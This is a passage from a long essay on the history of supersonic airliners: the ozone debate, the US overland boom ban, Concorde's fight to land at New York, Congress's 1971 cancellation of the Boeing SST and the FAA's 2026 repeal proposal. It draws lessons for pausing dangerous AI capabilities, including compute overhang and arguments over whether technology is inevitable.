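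In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, told a Senate subcommittee that supersonic airliners' effects on the atmosphere mattered "to the whole world". David Kurlander recounts that Train broke with the Nixon administration by saying so.

Scientists at that time focused mainly on water vapour. Burning jet fuel would add a lot of it to the stratosphere, which is very dry, and fragments of water molecules react with ozone. Scientists who met in Massachusetts in the summer of 1970 judged that the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust could be neglected. In November Halstead Harrison, a scientist at Boeing, calculated in the journal Science that water from the projected fleets might reduce the ozone overhead by 3.8 per cent. The following March James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, told a congressional committee that a loss of a few per cent could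 cause thousands of extra cases of skin cancer a year.

Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the others had dismissed the wrong gas. Jet engines make nitric oxide (NO) because their heat combines nitrogen and oxygen from the air. In the stratosphere it takes part in two reactions:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule (O₃). The second uses up a free oxygen atom that might otherwise have formed new ozone, and it releases the nitric oxide, which can then react with more ozone. Nitric oxide is therefore a catalyst, and a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, had argued in 1970 that natural nitrogen oxides helped control the ozone layer in this way. In August 1971 Johnston published a calculation in Science, concluding that the nitrogen oxides expected from a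 large SST fleet could cut the ozone layer by about half.

Congress had stopped paying for the American SST by then, so Johnston's paper cannot have caused the cancellation. It did lead to a much larger study, the Department of Transportation's Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which took about three years and reported at the turn of 1975. Its scientists concluded that about 30 Concordes and Tu-144s would have an effect too small to detect, but that fleets of several hundred larger aircraft would be a serious threat unless manufacturers greatly reduced their engines' nitrogen oxide emissions. The summary emphasized the first conclusion, and some newspapers reported that the danger had been disproved. Scientists who had worked on the problem objected that this was nearly the reverse of what the programme had found about large fleets.

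In 1977 chemists found that a related reaction was much faster than the models assumed. For a few years, some calculations showed that supersonic aircraft would cause almost no ozone loss, or even a slight gain. After further measurements in the 1980s, calculations again showed a loss. By the late 1990s NASA estimated that 500 supersonic airliners with much cleaner engines would most likely reduce ozone by less than 1 per cent.

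Johnston was right that nitrogen oxides mattered more than the water vapour others had been discussing, but his figure of one-half was a poor estimate of how much ozone a fleet would destroy. Later estimates don't show that the concern was a false alarm, because they assumed engines designed to avoid the problem. The ozone argument led to research but not to any restriction on Concorde, whose fleet was too small to do much damage.

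### The overland ban

Congress had already directed the FAA in July 1968 to make rules for controlling aircraft noise and sonic booms. The FAA proposed its Mach 1 limit for civil aircraft in 1970, and the final rule took effect on 27 April 1973. NASA says the surveys of cities under the test flights strongly influenced the decision.

The FAA limited speed instead of noise, which made the rule simple to enforce but also banned flights that might have disturbed nobody. At around Mach 1.15, in the right weather and at the right altitude, the air can bend the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground, an effect researchers measured in Nevada in 1970. Flying this way would have saved an airliner only a little time, and the pilot would have needed to know the weather along the route very precisely, so banning such flights made little difference at first.

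The speed limit mattered more for aircraft that manufacturers might build later. By October 1970, specialists at a NASA conference agreed that supersonic flight over the country could be acceptable only if booms were no stronger than about 1 psf. Boeing's design would have produced much stronger booms, but the specialists had promising ideas for shaping an aircraft to weaken its boom. Under the rule, a company that made the boom weak enough would still have had to ask for an exception.

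The ban ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles for Concorde. Canada also prohibited supersonic overflights, and Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands, West Germany and Switzerland indicated they were unlikely to allow them. Pan American had given up its options three months before the American rule took effect, but by then airlines had known about the proposal for more than two years. The ban's effect is hard to separate from the effects of Concorde's short range and high costs, because each made the others worse. An aircraft confined to ocean routes had few to choose from, and Concorde lacked the range for many of them.

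### Landing in New York

Concorde could still fly to American airports, where opponents objected to its take-off noise. Its turbojets and afterburners were extremely loud, and measurements close to the runway at two American airports found it more than 10 decibels louder than ordinary airliners. People hear a 10-decibel increase as roughly a doubling of loudness.

In February 1976 the Transportation Secretary, William Coleman, allowed British Airways and Air France a 16-month trial, with up to four flights a day to Kennedy Airport in New York and two to Dulles, outside Washington. Flights began in May at Dulles, which the federal government owned. But Kennedy belonged to the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which banned Concorde that March while it studied the noise. Carol Berman, who lived near the airport, led local protests with the Emergency Coalition to Stop the SST.

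The Port Authority looked like a veto point, a body that can stop a project by refusing it. The airlines sued, and in May 1977 a federal judge, Milton Pollack, ruled that the ban was invalid because it conflicted with Coleman's decision. An appeals court reversed him in June, holding that an airport's owner could set its own noise limits, even for an aircraft the federal government had admitted, as long as the limits were reasonable and did not discriminate.

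The Port Authority still lost on the facts. Concorde could meet the noise limit already in force at Kennedy, and after more than a year the Port Authority had not produced a new standard that applied to every aircraft. Pollack struck down the ban again in August, and the appeals court agreed in September because the delay was unreasonable. On 17 October the Supreme Court refused to keep the ban in place. Concorde began passenger service to Kennedy on 22 November 1977, nearly two years after its first commercial flight.

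## Why did the United States cancel its supersonic airliner in 1971?

Congress stopped funding Boeing's 2707 in 1971, more than six years before Concorde reached New York, so Concorde had no American competitor when it arrived. Many histories credit the environmental movement with that decision. According to others, the aircraft had already failed commercially, so the protesters defeated a project with no future. The two explanations overlap because some of the aircraft's worst commercial problems came from limits on noise.

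### A race with conditions attached

Najeeb Halaby, the head of the FAA, was the programme's chief advocate in Washington. Three days after Britain and France announced Concorde in November 1962, he wrote to President Kennedy that the United States would lose 50,000 jobs, $4 billion in income and $3 billion in capital if it did not build a rival. He also predicted that supersonic airliners were coming "as surely as tomorrow" and that people would be flying in them by 1980.

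Kennedy launched the programme in June 1963. He capped the government's share at $750 million and wanted manufacturers to pay at least a quarter of the development cost, according to Heppenheimer's NASA history, *The Space Shuttle Decision* (1999). Kennedy also told Congress what might justify changing course or stopping: technical problems that engineers could not overcome, poor economics, or sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. Primack and von Hippel call this list prophetic in *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s.

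The economics looked poor from the start. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that there was "no economic justification for an SST program". The manufacturers objected to paying even a quarter of the cost. In December 1963 two outside reviewers, the former World Bank president Eugene Black and the industrialist Stanley Osborne, advised the government to pay 90 per cent, stop treating the project as a race with Concorde, and start with a research aircraft.

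President Johnson then put Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara in charge of a committee overseeing the SST. McNamara had resisted the Air Force's plans for a Mach 3 bomber of similar size, and he knew how much trouble engineers were having with a secret Mach 3 spy plane. He wanted refined designs and a serious economic case before anyone built a prototype, which delayed the choice of a contractor until the end of 1966.

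The delay probably helped the opponents. If Boeing had started on prototypes in 1964, it might have flown one before they organised. Primack and von Hippel suggest that the programme could also have ended sooner, between 1964 and 1968, if competent critics had been able to reach both the public and the government.

### A heavier and louder aircraft

Kennedy proposed a 350,000-pound aircraft that would be no noisier at airports than existing jets. Boeing's swing-wing design weighed 750,000 pounds, and much of the excess came from the machinery that held and moved the wings. The plane would have had about half its intended range with its planned 313 passengers, according to Time's *Aircraft Swing to a New Wing*.

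In 1966 an unnamed official told The New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." When Boeing gave up the swing wing in 1968, the FAA could accept a smaller aircraft with worse economics or a larger one with a stronger boom, or it could cancel. It chose the larger one, which engineers expected to produce booms of 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration, compared with Kennedy's limits of 1.5 and 2.

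The FAA gave little weight to airport noise. NASA had warned in 1960 that designers should consider noise early, but the FAA picked General Electric's afterburning turbojet over a quieter turbofan from Pratt & Whitney. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had reviewed the programme for the White House, later told Congress that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together.

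Garwin compared the SST's 125 decibels with the 108 allowed for a new subsonic jet. Every 10 decibels is a tenfold increase in sound power, so a 17-decibel gap means 10^1.7, or about 50 times as much power. But people hear each 10-decibel increase as roughly a doubling in loudness, so the SST would have sounded about three times as loud as one jumbo jet. Garwin's arithmetic was correct, but his comparison made the difference seem much larger than it would have sounded to a listener.

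The boom had also cut the possible market. Boeing's managers thought they could sell as many as 1,200 aircraft if airlines could fly them supersonically anywhere, but only 500 if they had to stay over water. At $40 million each, the difference came to $28 billion. After further boom tests in 1966, officials coordinating the programme quickly agreed that the aircraft could never fly supersonically over land, according to the historian Mel Horwitch, whom Heppenheimer quotes. But the FAA still included overland flights in many of its market forecasts.

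In 1969 President Nixon ordered two reviews. Panels from several government departments doubted that the SST could compete with ordinary jets and judged that a very high percentage of people under its path would find the boom intolerable. Garwin's panel of outside experts recommended ending the contracts. Nixon continued the programme that September, though his administration promised that the aircraft would not fly supersonically over the United States.

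All three dangers on Kennedy's list had materialised by then. But the officials who had to decide whether to stop worked for presidents who wanted the aircraft. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had recommended against the subsidy in March 1969, but a year later he defended it, telling a congressman "I am a soldier".

### How Congress stopped the money

The SST's main supporters in the Senate were Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, both from Boeing's home state of Washington. They chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars of other spending, so their colleagues had reason to stay on good terms with them. After one vote in 1967, Magnuson boasted that he could have persuaded half of the roughly 19 senators who opposed him if he had needed their votes.

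William Proxmire of Wisconsin led the opposition, objecting mostly to the cost. He argued that if the aircraft was such a good investment, Boeing should borrow the money from banks, as it had for the 747. He also pointed out that Nixon wanted $290 million in one year for an aircraft that would serve 0.5 per cent of the population, while the government was spending $204 million on urban public transport.

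In September 1970 more than a dozen prominent economists published statements against the project. They ranged from Milton Friedman, a champion of free markets, to John Kenneth Galbraith, who favoured a much larger role for government. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, responded to the promise of local jobs. The Transportation Department had sent members of Congress a map of the subcontract money their states could expect. Eads drew another showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes for the SST than they would receive.

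Accounts of the votes that followed disagree about their order and dates. The roll calls collected by Voteview, a database of congressional votes, settle most of the disagreements:

| Date | Chamber | Decision | Vote | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1969 | Senate | Refused to strike SST funds | 22–58 | Voteview |
| 27 May 1970 | House | Kept SST funds | 176–163 (disputed) | Heppenheimer |
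| 3 December 1970 | Senate | Struck $289.9 million | 52–41 | Voteview |
| 18 March 1971 | House | Struck further funds | 217–204 | Voteview |
| 18 March 1971 | House | Confirmed that decision | 215–204 | Voteview |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Refused to restore the funds | 46–51 | Voteview |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | Struck $85.3 million meant to revive the project | 58–37 | Voteview |

Primack and von Hippel report that the House vote of May 1970 was 176 to 172. By either count, the vote was far closer than the lopsided votes of 1969.

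The programme survived the Senate's vote in December 1970. Negotiators from the two chambers restored its funding and the House accepted their compromise, but opponents in the Senate filibustered the bill until the chamber set the compromise aside on 29 December. The legal texts in the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023) show that a stopgap law of 2 January 1971 kept the SST funded until 30 March, so the new Congress had to vote again. On 30 March a second stopgap law extended the rest of the transport budget to the end of June but excluded "Civil Supersonic Aircraft Development".

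The House's 215–204 vote came before the Senate acted, though some popular accounts date it to May 1971. The House's votes that May were on different questions. On 12 May it narrowly voted to revive the project with $85.3 million, which the Senate struck a week later. The House then voted on how much to pay the companies for winding the project up, and chose $97.3 million over the Senate's $155.8 million, according to *S.S.T. Move* (1971), a Reuters report in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper.

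A new House rule may have helped the opponents. Until January, members could decide such questions without a public record of how each of them voted. Representative Sidney Yates used the new rule to demand that clerks record the names. The margin was so small that a few members' fear of their voters could have decided the result, although nobody can tell how they would have voted in private.

The 1970 election made less difference. Time's *How the SST Died* noted that seven of the 11 new senators voted against the aircraft, the same margin as among their predecessors. Seventeen Republican senators and almost half of the Republican representatives voted against Nixon on the aircraft.

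### Did the campaign kill it?

The timing of the Senate's reversal supports the view that the campaign was decisive. In December 1969 senators backed the SST by 58 to 22, even though Representative Henry Reuss had already forced the release of the departmental panels' damaging findings. Public evidence that the aircraft was a poor investment had therefore barely affected the vote. Environmental groups then formed their coalition, and opponents made the SST an issue in state election campaigns. Within a year of the 1969 vote, 30 more senators voted to stop the funding. An aide to Magnuson later explained that trading votes works only until an issue becomes national.

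Historians who emphasise the movement differ about why it succeeded. *The Great Boomdoggle* treats the sonic boom as the main reason. Primack and von Hippel agree that public opposition stopped the aircraft, but they think most members of Congress finally turned against it because they had better uses for the money.

The end of the Senate debate fits the second view better. On 30 November 1970, Magnuson and Jackson introduced a bill to ban sonic booms over land because they feared the SST would be defeated. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, then voted to end the SST's funding. If the boom had been the only serious objection, the bill should have saved the aircraft.

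Opponents did have reasons to doubt that such a ban would last. Proxmire had warned that airlines losing money on ocean routes would press for a few routes over land, and then for more. That August Nixon had told schoolchildren that by 1980 they would fly from Washington to Los Angeles in an hour and a half. No aircraft could fly that fast without making a sonic boom across the country.

The campaign and the economic case were also hard to separate. Economists had doubted the project since 1963, but the Coalition Against the SST, working with two of Senator William Fulbright's aides, persuaded the famous ones to publish their objections together. Without the campaign, Congress would have had much the same economic evidence but less reason to act on it.

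### Was the aircraft already dead?

The rival explanation begins in late 1969, before the SST became a national issue. The Department of Transportation told Boeing that the aircraft would have to meet an airport noise limit 12 decibels lower than before, or less than half as loud to a listener. To comply, Boeing would have needed heavier engines and a heavier wing. It now expected the SST to weigh 100,000 pounds more than a 747, carry two-thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much to buy. Boeing told the department that it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production, and that the government would have to pay for any further changes.

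On this account, Congress spent 1970 and early 1971 arguing about two prototypes of an aircraft that its builder did not intend to sell. But William Magruder, who by then ran the programme for the government, said royalties would repay the Treasury by the 300th sale and bring in a billion dollars of profit by the 500th. Representative Jack Brooks pointed out in the Congressional Record (1971) that, under the contract, the government would recover its money only if the aircraft met specific criteria, such as titanium construction and a design speed of at least Mach 2.2.

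No private funders rescued the project after the vote, which is consistent with a hopeless commercial case but doesn't prove one. Congress had withdrawn its own money but hadn't forbidden private funding, and Magruder asked a group of banks whether they would provide it. He doubted they would, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Project Likely to Die After Senate Vote* (1971). Boeing already owed its banks up to $1.2 billion, mostly because of the 747, so it might have struggled to borrow even for a good project.

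The main weakness of this explanation is that a poor commercial outlook does not by itself end a government programme. Britain and France finished Concorde after their officials had given up hope of commercial success. Nixon could have done something similar. He had promised only that the SST would not go into production until it met all environmental concerns, and the head of his new Environmental Protection Agency supported building at least the prototypes.

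The commercial problems therefore explain why American airlines would probably never have flown a fleet of 2707s, but the campaign better explains why Congress stopped funding the plane before a prototype had flown. If the Senate had voted in 1970 as it did in 1969, Boeing would probably have finished two prototypes. The government would then have had to decide whether to pay for production, perhaps just as oil prices were rising. It might well have refused, but only after spending several hundred million dollars more.

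Even if Boeing had privately given up by the end of 1969, regulation was part of the reason. The new noise limit, which followed years of complaints from people who lived near airports, made the aircraft heavier and more expensive. The expected ban on overland sonic booms had already removed more than half of the sales Boeing had hoped for. Both of these commercial problems began with objections to noise from people on the ground.

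Some of the aircraft's problems had nothing to do with the rules. The swing wing failed because it was too heavy, and an SST would have burned about twice as much fuel per seat as a 747 whatever the noise limits. The 2707 might have lost money even without regulation. The rules turned a doubtful investment into one that Boeing would not make with its own money.

### The fear of falling behind

Halaby had originally argued that the United States could not let Europe win. In 1970 the Transportation Department estimated that without an SST the country would lose $72 billion in foreign trade and payments by 1990. One of Nixon's panels had already reached the opposite conclusion, because Boeing could sell enough aircraft only if many more people traveled abroad, and many of them would be Americans spending their money overseas. The panel also thought Concorde's prospects were "very much in doubt".

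Henry Wallich, a Yale economist who advised the Treasury, was the only economist the coalition approached who did not want to end the subsidy. He thought there was a strong case for banning SSTs altogether, but said the United States should go ahead with its own if Concorde proved viable. Many members of Congress were in effect betting that Concorde would fail.

They were right, as no American airline bought a Concorde and its assembly lines had closed by 1980. The jobs forecasts were no better a guide to the effects of the cancellation. Boeing's airliner division shrank from a peak of 83,700 employees in 1968 to fewer than 30,000 by the end of 1970, before Congress stopped the SST. A recession and a collapse in orders for ordinary jets had caused most of the job losses.

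American withdrawal also made a European success less likely. According to a March 1971 editorial in a New Zealand newspaper (archived in Papers Past), Concorde's most likely customers were airlines flying the Atlantic, and the American decision raised doubts about the future of any supersonic aircraft. The United States competed with Concorde and also controlled access to the most valuable routes, so it could stop more easily than a country whose rivals did not need its airports.

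### Three programmes compared

| | Concorde | Boeing 2707 | Tu-144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public protest | Organised in Britain and the United States | National campaign | No comparable public campaign |
| Legislature able to cut funds | Yes in law, but British ministers feared France would sue | Yes, and it did | None independent of the government |
| Commercial prospects | Poor | Poor | Poor, though the airline did not need a profit |
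| Commitment to partners | Treaty with no withdrawal clause | None comparable | None comparable |
| Outcome | 14 aircraft in airline service, the last until 2003 | Cancelled before a prototype flew | Passenger flights for about seven months |

Britain and France put Concorde into service despite protests and poor prospects, so together these were not sufficient to stop a supersonic airliner before it flew. Mass protest was also not necessary for ending a service, since the Soviet Union gave up the Tu-144 without a comparable campaign.

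The three cases can't show whether poor returns were necessary for cancellation, because nobody built a profitable SST to compare them with. They also can't separate the effect of Congress from the effect of having no treaty. The United States had a legislature willing to cut the money and no partner to compensate, while Britain had a legislature unwilling to cut it and a treaty partner to compensate. The Soviet case helps a little, because Moscow also had no foreign partner but kept going, so having no treaty was evidently not enough to cause cancellation.

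The programmes also influenced one another, so they are not three independent trials. Kennedy started the American one partly because of Concorde, and American rules later damaged Concorde's market. Cancelling an aircraft before it flies may also have different causes from retiring one after 27 years.

### Conditions to test on AI

With more possible causes than cases, the history cannot produce a formula for abandoning a technology. It does suggest six conditions that made the American cancellation easier, and each can be checked against a dangerous AI capability:

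- The returns were poor. Boeing would not risk its own money on production, so the project depended on the government.
- Voters could perceive the harm. They could hear sonic booms and loud jets for themselves.
- There was a veto point. The programme needed new money from Congress, and Congress could refuse it.
- Passengers had an adequate substitute. The wide-body jet took a few hours longer to cross the Atlantic but was much cheaper per seat.
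- There were few producers. One company was building the American airframe and another the engines, and no other American company was ready to take over without public money.
- The country lost little by letting its rivals go ahead. Concorde won almost no customers and gave Britain and France no military or economic advantage over the United States.

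## What happens when a long ban is lifted?

Concorde had no rival after the Soviet Union gave up the Tu-144, but NASA went on studying supersonic airliners. Its largest effort, the High-Speed Research programme, began in 1990. NASA worked with Boeing and other companies on a 300-seat aircraft that would fly at Mach 2.4. The designers assumed the American ban on overland supersonic flight would remain, so they planned for ocean routes. By the late 1990s Boeing did not expect a profitable aircraft any time soon and cut back its share of the work, and NASA ended the programme in 1999.

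The ban stayed in force throughout. Companies could apply for special authorization to make supersonic test flights, but the FAA has issued only four, according to its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). They went to the rocket plane SpaceShipOne in 2003, a Gulfstream business jet in 2010, a small jet called the XB-1 in 2024 and an unmanned aircraft in 2026. The small number may not reflect a lack of interest, because the authorizations covered only research and testing inside a set area, and a company that proved its aircraft was quiet still couldn't have sold tickets.

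### The order and the proposal

Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, built the XB-1 to test ideas for a planned airliner called Overture. In early 2025 the XB-1 became the first American-made civil jet to break the sound barrier. It was flying over the Mojave Desert, and its sonic boom did not reach the ground.

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *US Paves Way for Supersonic Jets to Zoom Over Land Again*. The FAA did not issue even a proposal until 2 July 2026, more than a year later. Congress is also considering a bill, the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*.

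The public had until 17 August to comment on the FAA's proposal, and a week later the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as still pending. The FAA appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the ban remains law. The agency hopes to finish the rule by mid-2027.

### From a limit on speed to a limit on effect

The FAA chose a speed limit in 1973 because researchers couldn't say how strong a boom people would accept, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms in flight. The agency had no objection to speed itself, and said aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

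The 2026 proposal would replace the speed limit with three requirements. The boom's overpressure at the surface must not exceed 0.11 psf. The operator must show the FAA that its aircraft can meet that limit and that it has a way to stay within it on every route. The operator must also follow any conditions the FAA sets. Once the FAA is satisfied, the operator would not need permission for each flight or area.

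The limit covers secondary booms as well as the main one. Secondary booms are fainter and reach the ground after the upper atmosphere bends them back down, sometimes far from the aircraft. Concorde's reached the American coast while the plane was still over the Atlantic, which led the FAA to add a rule against them in 1978.

A boom of 0.11 psf is about a tenth as strong as the typical boom in the first weeks of the Oklahoma City tests. The FAA chose this level using NASA measurements of flights whose booms had turned back before reaching the ground, along with a 1980 study of Concorde's secondary booms in New England. At that level, only a low rumble and inaudible secondary booms remained. The FAA did not base the figure on what people would tolerate, because it still lacks the data to determine that.

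The proposal therefore does little for the other way of making supersonic flight quiet, which is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves don't merge into a loud boom. NASA built its X-59 research aircraft to test this. It first flew on 28 October 2025 and went supersonic the following June. NASA expects people on the ground to hear something like a car door closing, and plans to fly the X-59 over communities and ask residents what they think of the sound. Under the interim rule, an airliner with a similarly soft thump could not fly supersonically over land if the thump exceeded 0.11 psf, even if nobody minded it. The FAA says it needs more research before it can allow such flights.

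The proposal also leaves out "focus booms", the stronger booms that an aircraft can make when it accelerates through the speed of sound or turns sharply. The FAA argues that they are brief, affect small areas and can be managed by careful flight planning. People who live where airliners regularly accelerate might be more concerned.

In *CEI comments on enabling supersonic flight*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute backs the repeal but asks for a more flexible rule than the FAA has offered. A noise limit gives engineers a reason to make aircraft quieter, which a speed limit never did, but it is harder to enforce. Radar can show how fast an aircraft is flying, but the FAA can't put a microphone under every mile of its route. So the agency expects to rely on flight tests at first, and later on computer models checked against those tests.

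### How the boom can miss the ground

The XB-1 used a technique called Mach cutoff, which works because sound travels faster in warm air than in cold. In average conditions the speed of sound is about 660 miles an hour at 40,000 feet and about 760 at sea level. As a shock wave descends, its lower edge enters warmer air first and speeds up, so the wave gradually bends until it travels level and then back up.

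The wave turns at the height where the local speed of sound equals the speed of the aircraft. If the aircraft is slower than sound at ground level, the wave turns before it gets there. With no wind, the highest Mach number that works is therefore:

cutoff Mach number = speed of sound at the ground ÷ speed of sound at the aircraft's altitude

In average conditions this is 760 ÷ 660, or about Mach 1.15. Some pressure disturbance remains below the turning point, but it fades quickly. NASA compared the remaining noise to background street noise.

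Wind and temperature change the cutoff speed from place to place, and high ground leaves less room for the wave to turn. An airline would need accurate weather data along the route, a model that predicts where the boom will go, and a way to keep the aircraft below the limit. In the 1970s pilots had no practical way to follow a changing speed limit across a continent. The FAA expects that airlines could now do it with onboard software or instructions from a dispatch centre, but nobody has yet done it on a daily timetable.

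The FAA's public article *The Next Era of Supersonic Flight* suggests that supersonic aircraft could cut journey times by half or more. Aircraft relying on Mach cutoff couldn't do that over land. An ordinary jet cruises at around Mach 0.85, so flying at Mach 1.15 would shorten the cruise by about a quarter. Between New York and Los Angeles, that would save a little over an hour in still air. Halving the time would require Mach 1.7, and at that speed the boom would reach the ground. Until someone builds an aircraft whose shape makes it quiet enough to meet the noise limit, the proposal would in practice replace a speed limit of Mach 1 with one of about Mach 1.15.

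### What remains unsettled

Airport noise, which nearly kept Concorde out of New York, is still unresolved. The FAA has left take-off and landing noise to a second rule, and doesn't expect a manufacturer to seek approval for an airliner before that rule exists. According to *Regulatory Alert*, published by the airport executives' association AAAE, the FAA's general policy has been that supersonic airliners should meet the same airport noise standards as other aircraft. The FAA proposed writing this policy into its regulations in 1990, but withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it needed more research. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, doesn't expect to finish its own standard for quiet booms until 2031.

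Boom also has no finished engine. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other large engine makers declined to join, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Boom decided to develop its own engine. In November 2026 it first ran a prototype of the core, the central part that compresses air and burns fuel. The core started on the second attempt, though Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, said the team had put the chance of it starting at under 50 per cent. Boom plans to test a complete engine in mid-2027.

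Boom intends to sell that core in gas turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres before it sells any to airlines, according to *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026). Those sales could pay for the aircraft and show that the core is reliable, but they could also become a better business than the aircraft.

Boom lists 130 orders and pre-orders for Overture, including some from United Airlines. But United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October that the aircraft would miss Boom's 2029 target, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). Early orders may also commit an airline to very little, as Concorde's 74 options suggest.

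Fuel cost and demand are even harder to judge. Overture would have 60 to 80 seats, fewer than Concorde, so fewer passengers would share the cost of each flight. A modern engine should burn less fuel than Concorde's, but the aircraft would still have to overcome the extra drag of supersonic flight. The FAA lists routes, seat numbers, ticket prices and revenue among the things it cannot estimate. The only benefit it could quantify was about $2.4 million in paperwork savings over five years.

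### What the 53 years show

The American ban has already outlasted the aircraft it was written for by 23 years. The planned successor would cruise at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde did in 1976, and slower still over land. So far, the prospect of repeal has not led to a rush to make up for the lost decades.

The ban doesn't account for all of that delay. Concorde's losses would have discouraged a successor anyway, even for the ocean routes that the ban left open. But without an overland market, manufacturers had much less reason to spend money on a quieter design. The ban probably had its greatest effect on aircraft that nobody ever proposed.

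People who study AI are particularly interested in what follows a ban because of a possible problem called overhang, in which progress in a technology's inputs builds up during a pause and allows a sudden catch-up afterwards. Suppose every government stopped the development of more capable AI for five years while chipmakers kept improving their products. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, it would grow almost sixfold in that time. When the ban ended, developers could immediately train much larger models, and safety researchers would have less time to study each step than if progress had been steady.

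In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger's short answer was "No." He searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, followed by a pause and then a burst of growth back to the old trend. He counted a case only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, caused the pause and better inputs drove the recovery.

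His closest match was the land speed record. It rose until 1939, when war diverted industry to other work, and made little further progress until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose rapidly for two years. It did not quite return to the earlier trend, and it soon stalled again. Optical cables and particle accelerators also improved rapidly after pauses, but technical difficulties had caused those pauses.

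Heninger offers several explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, because the people who won it are still there to defend it and the industry that opposed it has become weaker. In 1974 American scientists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them the following year under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, who may not come back. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs will improve more slowly too.

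The first explanation weakens his survey as evidence about AI. If governments almost never lift a ban completely, there are few cases that show what happens when they do. The lack of examples may then be better evidence of how long bans last than of how fast a technology recovers.

Supersonic flight fits his account fairly well. The FAA wants to replace the ban with a strict noise limit, and the large engine makers have stayed out of supersonic projects. Jet engines improved enormously after 1973, but mostly through larger fans, which don't suit supersonic aircraft. Some progress did carry over, since better weather data and computing make Mach cutoff look practical. But the case is an imperfect test, because the ban is still in force and high costs would have held supersonic airliners back without it.

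AI's main input, chips, is much less specialised. The chips that train new models can also run existing ones, so a government could stop the training of more capable models while businesses kept buying chips to run the models they already had. Heninger doubts that chips would improve as quickly during a pause, because AI is such a large part of the market for them. His argument is strongest for a ban on all AI. A ban on one dangerous capability would barely affect chip sales, just as record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines. Those cars, his closest example of overhang, are therefore a better guide to a narrow ban on AI than the supersonic case is.

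AI developers could also respond much faster than aircraft makers. Boom has to finish an engine, build an airliner and get it certified before it can use a new rule. A company with a large data centre could start training a bigger model the day a ban ended, using chips it had been running for other customers the day before.

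## Do useful technologies always get built in the end?

A common view is that if something is possible and gives its owner an advantage, someone will eventually build it. A 53-year ban does not disprove this. Supporters of the view can reply that supersonic airliners gave nobody much of an advantage, or that 53 years is too short a test. If they are right, people can delay a dangerous AI capability but not prevent it.

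### The case for inevitability

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. He argued that leaving a technology unfunded only delays the capability, because people may reach it by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort.

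Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while other research continued. He also points out that people who obtain a capability need not use it. Supersonic airliners therefore fit the conjecture, because engineers had the capability by the end of the 1960s and airlines stopped using it later. A pause of 50 or 500 years would fit too, since the conjecture has no deadline.

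Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has tried to explain why people so often use what they can build. Technology opens a door, he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in 2025, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his view, a group can live however it likes for a while, but to last and spread it needs resources that other groups also want, and one of those groups may eventually attack it. Once one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others have to adopt it too or fall behind. Most do so before they are defeated, because their leaders see the danger coming.

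Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from the early 1600s. He says they gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. About 15 years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, thought Japan had held out so long only because it was an island.

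Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being attacked or coerced, so stronger competition between states speeds adoption. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, quotes MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote more bluntly that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

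Many historians and sociologists of technology disagree that useful technologies always get built. When they study closely how a particular machine came about, they find people arguing, choosing and taking wrong turns, and no force pushing everyone towards one result. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites Roland's *War and Technology* for the view that even military technologies are not inevitable. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a critique of research on information access, raises the political objection that people who assume an AI-shaped future is inevitable end up trying only to moderate or delay its harms.

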